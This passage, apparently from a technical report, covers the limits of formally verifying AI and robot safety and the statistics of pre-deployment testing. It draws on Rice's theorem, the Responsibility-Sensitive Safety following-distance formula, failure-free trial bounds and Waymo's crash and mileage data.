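2. Use the checker to build a contrary program. Given the text of some program, it runs the checker on that program with its own text as input, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", it runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops.
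3. Now give the contrary program its own text. If the checker answers "stops", the contrary program runs forever. If the checker answers "runs forever", the contrary program stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this to harm. Applied to a robot, the argument uses a program that first runs another program, T, with the motors off, and then drives the robot into the nearest person if T ever stops. The robot harms somebody if and only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a robot's program was harmful could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

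For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To certify this robot as harmless, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose that a program q has the property and that a program that never produces any output lacks it. For any program x and input w, build a new program that first runs x on w and then, if x stops, behaves exactly like q. The new program has the property if x stops and lacks it if x runs forever, so a checker for the property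 would solve the halting problem. If a program that never produces any output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem and concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe. Yampolskiy also gives his own proof that nobody can predict every decision of a machine smarter than any person. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as smart as the machine, which is a contradiction. Even if the proof is right, it only rules out predicting every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes, and notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its moves in advance but could predict that it would try to win.

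### Designers choose which program to build

Rice's theorem is about procedures that work for every program. It leaves open whether someone can decide if a particular program has a property, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

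Designers can also make programs easy to check. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes but not what its text looks like, and a checker can easily decide whether a program's last line reads

speed = min(requested speed, 6)

If nothing else can send commands to the motor, that line guarantees that no command exceeds 6 kilometres an hour, however complicated the rest of the program is.

A company can also refuse to use any program that it cannot verify. Its checker would then label each program either "proved safe" or "not proved", and the company would reject Alfonseca and colleagues' robot unless somebody supplied a proof that T never stops. It would also reject some harmless programs, which would make its robots less useful but not more dangerous. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that such rejections are unavoidable, because no fixed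 verifier can certify every policy-compliant case when cases can be arbitrarily complex.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that restricted programs are not enough for a superintelligence, which they assume must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that even a very capable AI could be designed not to run arbitrary programs. A delivery robot doesn't need to run them. But a robot whose language model writes new control code for every task is closer to the case Alfonseca and colleagues describe, because nobody can inspect the code before the robot leaves the depot.

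For such systems, checking each output may be better than checking the program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no single procedure can check every possible AI, but argue that designers can build safe ones from parts already proved safe. One of their designs passes every output through a judge, a program that either approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. This works only if the AI always produces an output, and a model that runs in a loop may never finish, so they add a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. In the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a timer that applies the brakes if no command arrives within, say, 50 milliseconds.

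The weak point of this design is that its default action is not always harmless. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not when it blocks a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs to get off the road. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a similar problem with software agents that carry out transactions. In one test, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. A kitchen robot that blocks its own unsafe movements one at a time could likewise get stuck holding a pan of boiling water.

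In principle, we can always find out whether a program on a real computer will stop, because the computer's memory is limited. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Some people conclude that the halting problem is irrelevant to real computers, but Melo and colleagues point out that the checking computer would have to be much bigger than the one it checks. Testing every input is also impractical. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Practical proofs have to cover many cases at once, as the line with the speed limit does.

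### Proofs about machines that move

To prove anything about where a robot goes, engineers have to model its motion as well as its software. They often use a *hybrid automaton*, a model with several modes, such as "drive", "brake" and "wait". Position and speed change smoothly within a mode, and the software decides when to switch. The main safety question, called reachability, is whether the system can ever get from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one, such as moving at full speed half a metre from a person.

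*Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. One reason is that an exact position can store an unlimited amount of information. A model could record the number n as a distance of 1/2ⁿ metres, and two such counters are enough to simulate any computer, so a general method for deciding reachability would also solve the halting problem. No real robot could store numbers this way, because at n = 40 the distance is about a hundredth of the width of an atom, and even a slight vibration would destroy the record. *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* (2013) describes methods that include such disturbances in the model, partly to get round the undecidability.

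Reachability is decidable for some simpler classes. One is the timed automaton, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks. Another is the initialised rectangular automaton, in which each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range and gets a new starting value whenever that range changes. If the robot drives at 1.4 to 1.6 metres per second for 9.5 to 10.5 seconds, it will travel 13.3 to 16.8 metres, so it cannot reach a kerb 17 metres away. However, according to *Bounded epsilon-Reach Set Computation* (2012), neither class includes the linear equations that engineers widely use for controlled motion.

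For more realistic models, engineers usually compute an over-estimate, a region guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach. If the region contains no forbidden state, the robot is safe according to the model. If it does contain one, the robot may be unsafe or the estimate may be too large. An under-estimate, which contains only states the robot can reach, can settle some of these cases by showing that the robot can reach a forbidden state.

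Over-estimates can grow very quickly. Suppose a robot has located a cup to within a 10-centimetre square, and it turns on the spot in eight steps of 45 degrees. Relative to the robot, the square tilts with each step. If the software replaces the tilted square each time with the smallest upright square that contains it, the side grows by a factor of √2 per step. After a full turn the side is 160 centimetres, although the robot faces its original direction again and the cup hasn't moved. Software that tracks tilted squares avoids this particular problem but needs more calculation.

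### A provably safe distance between two cars

Engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed a well-known set of provable rules for driverless cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule, from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gives the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

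If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- d is the gap between the cars
- v_r is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the most the front car might brake

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, then

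d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

The proof assumes that B is larger than b. In the worst case the front car brakes as hard as it can, and once the two cars have the same speed, it slows down faster than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures it is not negative at the end. The rear car never hits the front car if it starts braking, after its response time, whenever the gap becomes smaller than d. This holds however long the journey is and whatever the front driver does within the limits.

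Suppose it rains, and the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs a gap of about 58.8 metres, but its software still keeps 40.4 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car hits it at 10.5 metres per second, or about 38 kilometres an hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that b is at least 4, and in the rain b is only 3.

| Situation | b | B | Safe gap (metres) |
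|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| Wet road under the rear car only | 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| Wet road under both cars | 3 | 6 | 50.4 |
| Dry road, front car might stop instantly | 4 | unlimited | 65.4 |

The designers could choose more cautious values, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that if B were unlimited, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

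*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the model's assumptions in detail. Brakes fade when they overheat, and one car's tyres may be on ice while the other's are on a cleared track. A boulder could stop the front car faster than its brakes would, and a lorry could spill a load of slime eels. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds a "no comet" assumption, which none of the model's explicit principles covers.

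Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula fails if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the rear car is travelling at 30 and brakes at 8. If we ignore the response time, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres, because the rear car needs 6.25 metres more to stop. But the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before the speeds are equal, so the cars collide before they stop. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula.

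Koopman and colleagues also suggest how cars can allow for ice without leaving enormous gaps between them in summer. A robot's *operating domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is permitted to work. The researchers divide this domain into many smaller ones, each with its own limits on braking, and prove a safe gap for each. With both cars at 25 metres per second, the gaps in their example range from 1.4 to 727 metres. The car may still pick the wrong domain, but engineers then know to look for the risk there.

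Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for covers only accidents that their car causes. Other cars could still hit it and injure its passengers. They say that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't escape if the cars beside it swerve into it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

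The following-distance rule is a small example. Its world model consists of the laws of motion and the limits a, b, B and ρ. Its specification is that the rear car must not hit the front car, and the proof serves as the verifier. For a complete driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full rulebook, a simpler backup system, and runtime monitors, which are separate components that check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold.

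They think the world model can allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting people exactly, as long as the verifier shows that the robot is safe for each of them. Suppose the model's only assumption about children is that they can run in any direction at up to 4 metres per second. If the delivery robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about one second and one metre to stop from 6 kilometres an hour. A child can cover about 4.1 metres in that time. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within about 5.2 metres, we can guarantee that it will be stationary before anyone touches it, without predicting what any child will do. But the robot would hardly ever move on a busy pavement. To let it move more, the designers would have to assume more about children, and those assumptions might be false.

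Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss the objection that chaos and complexity make an accurate world model impossible. They reply that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that updates its commands ten times a second takes 360,000 steps in a ten-hour day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the day is only about 70 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, ε would have to be about one in 360 million. The robot might do much better than the guarantee, because most errors in the model would not hurt anybody. But a strong guarantee over a long period requires an extremely accurate model, and nobody has shown how to verify such a small ε for a street full of people.

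They have two further replies. One is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would need reliable plans, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument helps little with household robots, which can hurt people through clumsiness, without any plan. The other is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least explicit. That seems right and is probably the best argument for the proposal. For example, an engineer who reads the assumption "b is at least 4" knows that wet roads need attention.

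### Does the model match the street?

Critics doubt that the approach can guarantee physical events. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

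The essay also compares the proposal with structural engineering, where calculations estimate when a bridge will fail but don't guarantee that it won't. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to make the opposite point. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Dalrymple and colleagues count a limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. They still disagree about whether anyone can calculate a trustworthy limit for a machine that deals with people.

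*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, similarly argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. The talk adds that even a small AI model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for current verification tools, and that proofs which ignore rounding errors don't apply to real computers. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can partly avoid the size problem, because it also allows a verifier to check the system's outputs instead of its internal workings. But checking outputs requires an even better world model, because the verifier has to work out what each movement will do to the people nearby.

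Writing the specification may be even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a household robot should carry out various tasks while ensuring that no harm comes to humans, but they acknowledge that harm is vague and difficult to define formally. Suppose we prove that the delivery robot never moves while a person is within a metre of it. The robot that traps a wheelchair user in the road by standing still satisfies this specification.

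Translating rules from ordinary language into formal language can introduce further mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translations usually have correct grammar but often the wrong meaning, so proofs based on them risk giving false assurance. For instance, "stop if a person is in front of you" might become "if the camera detects a person, set the speed to zero". A robot that fails to detect somebody in an inflatable costume can then run into them without violating the formal rule.

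### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few companies attempted them, but AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard mathematics. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a short, well-tested program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, adds that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, since a program can pass a set of test cases and still fail on others.

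Rapid progress in AI has changed the programme. ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for writing proofs because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million for that work had moved to tools for modelling and verification. ARIA had also become less hopeful that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards.

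The programme's first target is cybersecurity, which suits proof well because much of what must be modelled is software. An earlier American project used verified software components in a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann lists robots in human environments only as a possible later application. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but says that the necessary world models are still hard to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI will make it practical to verify much more software but will not eliminate all risks.

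Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can also help with this, for example by searching for situations in which a robot obeys its specification and still hurts somebody. But a proof cannot show that a particular car can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a particular wet road, so somebody has to measure its braking there.

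## How much can testing show before a robot is deployed?

Measuring how often a robot will hurt somebody takes much longer than measuring a car's braking on a wet road, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. This is because the safer the robot is, the fewer accidents there are to count.

### A record without failures

Suppose the delivery robot crosses side roads 300 times in trials and never endangers anyone. Its failure rate might be zero, or it might have been lucky. If each crossing goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n crossings without a failure is

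(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2 per cent, the chance of 300 clean crossings would be only 0.2 per cent, so we can more or less rule out a rate that high. To find the highest rate that we can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence, we set the chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean crossings, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular robot's rate is below the bound, and somebody with good reason to distrust the robot before the trials should still distrust it somewhat afterwards. The trials also have to be independent. If the robot crosses the same quiet road 300 times in one dry week, the company learns a lot about that road but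 little about any other.

After one failure the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and after two it is about 6.3/n.

### Why 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company needs

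3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

It takes far more driving to show that a slightly safer car is safer. If driverless cars had 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes.

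A much safer car needs far fewer test miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of two or fewer. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths would average about 1.3, with an 87 per cent chance of two or fewer. That distance would therefore usually be enough to show that such a fleet is safer than human drivers, but not how much safer.

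### How far driverless fleets have driven

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest American fleet and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026) reports that in October Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million. That is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, though the fleet still hasn't met their test.

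The test requires a record without deaths. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). If this death counts against Waymo, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. One reason to count it is that the figure for human drivers also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless.

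The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's data because it includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* adds that new cars are much safer than the average car, which is twelve years old, so some of a new fleet's advantage may come from the vehicle. Waymo itself has concluded that its cars haven't driven enough miles to support a finding about deaths.

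Other fleets are further from showing that their death rate is below that of human drivers. Tesla announced 10 million miles in December 2026, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Even if every mile had been driverless and nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for operators that don't publish their mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

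When serious crashes are few, chance can make a fleet look more dangerous or safer than it is. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single crash accounts for a third of Waymo's rate, and without it the two rates would be equal.

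A more basic problem is that Waymo's cars drove these miles after deployment, on public streets with nobody at the wheel, so the record could not have informed the decision to deploy them.

### Why old miles lose value

The 3/n bound applies only to the machine tested, under the test conditions. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer warns that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its accumulated miles.

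On the strictest view, the count of miles driven must restart with every software update. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If it released new software every four weeks, each version would cover about 16 million miles. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, they could show only that the version's death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles.

That is probably too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. If engineers can show that the new version is at most c times as likely to fail as the old one in any situation, the old miles still give a bound of 3c/n. But justifying a value for c is difficult. Even an update with a narrow purpose can fail to achieve it. Most reported incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses happened after the company had installed a fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

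Data collected before an update can also overstate the risk after it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American driverless vehicles had about 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Pooling the two years would have overestimated the rate for 2025.

A new city changes the situations instead of the software. Let pᵢ be the chance of failure in situation i, and let rᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of that situation in the old and new cities. The failure rates are then

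old rate = Σ rᵢpᵢ and new rate = Σ qᵢpᵢ

If no situation is more than c times as common in the new city as in the old one, the new rate is at most c times the old rate, and the bound is again 3c/n. But if the new city has snow and the old one had none, no value of c meets this condition, and the old miles provide no bound. This matters for Waymo, which notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Its crash data cover five areas, but it already operates in 15 American cities and plans to add 15 more (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

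Results have differed even between cities without snow. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small.

Insurers have to set a price for a new city anyway. They often use a weighted average,

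estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate of all cities

where Z lies between 0 and 1. If a city has had 8 crashes per million miles, the average is 5, and Z is 0.3, the estimate is 5.9. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used a more elaborate version on 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46. A low weight can mean that a city's record is thin or that the cities seem to differ little, and with four cities it is hard to tell which. In a city where the fleet has never driven, Z is zero, and the estimate depends entirely on how similar the other cities are. Jang calculates that a method for measuring that similarity would show a detectable advantage only after about twelve cities.

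### How often will the robot meet something new?

An operator can foresee conditions such as snow, but would also like to know how often its robot will meet things that nobody thought to list. The operator can get some information about this from the robot's log, using a method that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher.

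Suppose the delivery robot records 10,000 encounters and its operator sorts them into types, such as "dog on a lead" or "ladder across the pavement". Most types occur many times, but 120 of them occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is

f₁/n = 120/10,000 = 1.2 per cent

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of encounters.

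To see why, pick one encounter from the log at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. It would be new to the robot only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, and this is true of 120 encounters in 10,000. In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of the estimate is

E[f₁/n] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is exactly the chance that an encounter's type was absent from the n − 1 encounters before it. The estimate therefore applies to n − 1 encounters instead of n, which hardly matters when n is 10,000. Random error matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that no method can guarantee an average squared error below 0.25/n for every possible distribution. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of half a percentage point in the worst case.

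The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent. If the operator counts camera images instead of encounters, a single mattress may appear in 50 images in a row. Mattresses will then look common in the log, f₁ will be too low, and the robot will seem to have seen nearly everything.

How many situations count as new also depends on how finely the operator divides them into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied recordings from wearable motion sensors. Classifying the recordings by activity alone gave 14 types, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. Similarly, if an operator treats a brown dog on a three-metre lead in light rain as its own type, almost every situation will be new. The operator should separate two situations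 only if the robot might need to act differently in them.

The estimate does not hold under distribution shift. *NOVA* (2026) states it only for another draw from the current distribution. If the robot's log comes from May and June, the 1.2 per cent does not apply to October, when there are wet leaves, early darkness and children in Halloween costumes.

Most new things are harmless, so the operator also needs to know how the robot copes with them. If B is the share of encounters that are new, then

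failure rate = (1 − B) × rate in familiar situations + B × rate in new ones

Suppose the robot fails in one familiar encounter in 10,000 and one new encounter in 100. If B, the share of encounters that are new, is 1.2 per cent, the robot fails about 2.2 times per 10,000 encounters, and more than half of those failures happen in new encounters. The failure rate in new situations is the hardest of these numbers to measure, because a situation stops being new once the company has tested it.

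### A standard for hazards without faults

The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means protection from hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a car may brake sharply because its camera mistakes a picture on a lorry for a pedestrian. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. The robot that traps a wheelchair user at the kerb presents the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses, but the standard applies only to road vehicles.

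ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or by excluding them from the operating domain. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because developers must first find them, using long drives, unusual tests and simulation. Once found, they can be handled like other known scenarios. Developers also have to argue that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all chosen safety measures are in place, is acceptable.

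This is a sensible way to organise the work, but a company can't use it to determine when the search is finished. The Good–Turing estimate helps a little because it indicates how much the robot has yet to see, though not how much of that is hazardous. Knowing about a scenario also doesn't mean the robot can handle it. Sataua reports that California's regulator restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 because the company's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures earlier that year.

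### What simulation adds

Simulation can test a robot on a million road crossings overnight without endangering anyone. It can also replay real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many human mistakes. But people had caused all the reconstructed crashes, so the exercise could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

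A simulator is also a model, so it can be wrong about the street. If it leaves out wet cobbles and the robot skids on them once every 10 million kilometres, a billion simulated kilometres won't show it. For any test run,

P(failure in reality) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + P(success in simulation but failure in reality)

A company can estimate the first term on the right very accurately by running more simulations. To measure the second, it has to repeat simulated runs with a real robot, so the 3/n bound applies again. If 1,000 matched runs produce no case in which the real robot failed and the simulated one succeeded, the second term could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. The number of real tests therefore limits how low a failure rate the company can establish using simulation, unless engineers have other good reasons to trust the simulator.

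Gat's 1995 simulation did better than chance, but that is a long way from being accurate to one failure in a million.

Engineers now also use learned world models, which are neural networks trained on video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement, so nobody has to program the physics of a wet glass. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested eight versions of its robot control software in a world model based on the video generator Veo, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team reported that the world model accurately predicted the versions' relative performance, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects.

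That is useful for choosing between versions, but a simulator can rank them correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. Suppose three versions succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time in simulation and 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the time in reality. The correlation is 1, but the best version fails 30 per cent of the time in simulation, three times its real rate of 10 per cent. Another simulator could underestimate the failure rate instead. A learned world model is also likely to be least reliable in situations missing from its training videos, which are often situations the robot hasn't encountered either.

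### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen. A search program varies conditions such as the light, the speed of a cyclist or the position of a parked van, keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to an accident, and repeats. If it finds a failure, engineers can reproduce it with a dummy on a test track. If it finds none, the result is hard to interpret, because a better search might have found one.

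The number of failures that a search finds is not a failure rate, since the search deliberately makes dangerous situations common. Testers can correct for this if they know how common the situations really are. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one crossing in 100,000. The testers simulate 5,000 such crossings, and the robot hits the child in 20 of them, or 0.4 per cent. The rate of this kind of accident is then

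0.004 × 1/100,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 25 million crossings. With ordinary simulated traffic, the testers would have needed about 25 million crossings to expect even one such accident. In 2023 Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan reported that simulated drivers trained to create dangerous situations could speed up safety tests by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

The corrected accident rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how often children run out. If they run out ten times as often as the testers believe, the true rate is ten times the calculated one. The calculation also leaves out accidents that the search did not look for, so it gives the rate for one scenario, not for the whole street.

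### Which failure rates can testing establish?

Much depends on how often people accept that the failure may happen. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed to test driverless cars against three human benchmarks:

| What the company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
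| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than the human rate, if the true rate is 20 per cent lower (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large fleets have driven far enough for their crash and injury rates to be measured. Waymo's record contains about 180 crashes with a reported injury, enough to estimate the average rate of such crashes to within about 15 per cent for the software and streets in that record. But a company rarely has that many miles of driving before it releases a robot.

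Suppose the delivery company tests 50 robots, each covering 40 kilometres a day. To show that the robots block a kerb less than once per 1,000 kilometres, it needs 3,000 kilometres without a blockage, which takes a day and a half. To show that they seriously injure somebody less than once per 10 million kilometres, it needs 30 million kilometres without such an injury, which takes 41 years.

The company can shorten this by testing one scenario at a time. If a dummy child runs in front of the robot 3,000 times on a test track and the robot always stops, its failure rate in that scenario is below 0.1 per cent. If real children run out in much the same way once per 10,000 kilometres, the robot will hit a child less than once per 10 million kilometres. The company can do the same for cyclists, dogs and anything else on its list. It can't test situations that are missing from the list, so testing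 before release cannot establish a very low total rate of serious injury in an open environment. Kalra and Paddock expected some of this uncertainty to remain even with better methods, and suggested pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

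## What has happened when robots were released into open environments?

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented robots in an open environment. Their crash rate has been steady and low, but they have made mistakes that Waymo did not expect. Few of these mistakes ended in a collision, so crash statistics miss most of them.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Of the 271.3 million miles that the fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, Phoenix accounted for 92.1 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences imply roughly these numbers:

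| Kind of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The percentage is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. If the count varies only by chance, the long-run average for that distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction would then be between 85 and 99 per cent, even if the human figure were exactly right.

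The rate of injury crashes is steady enough to forecast. An earlier Waymo update (2026) covered 220 million miles up to the end of March and reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 per cent. Those figures imply about 155 injury crashes, or 0.70 per million miles. Applying that rate to the next 51 million miles would have predicted about 36, with a range of 24 to 48 to allow for chance. The actual number was about 28, give or take five because the published percentages are rounded. Nobody could have predicted in March where or when any of those crashes would happen.

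### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Robots report their crashes much more completely than people do, so a fair comparison takes some work. Waymo's method has four main steps:

1. It divides the crashes in police records by the miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles in the same areas and leaving out freeways.
2. It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because the federal government estimates that 32 per cent of such crashes never reach the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbags.
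3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
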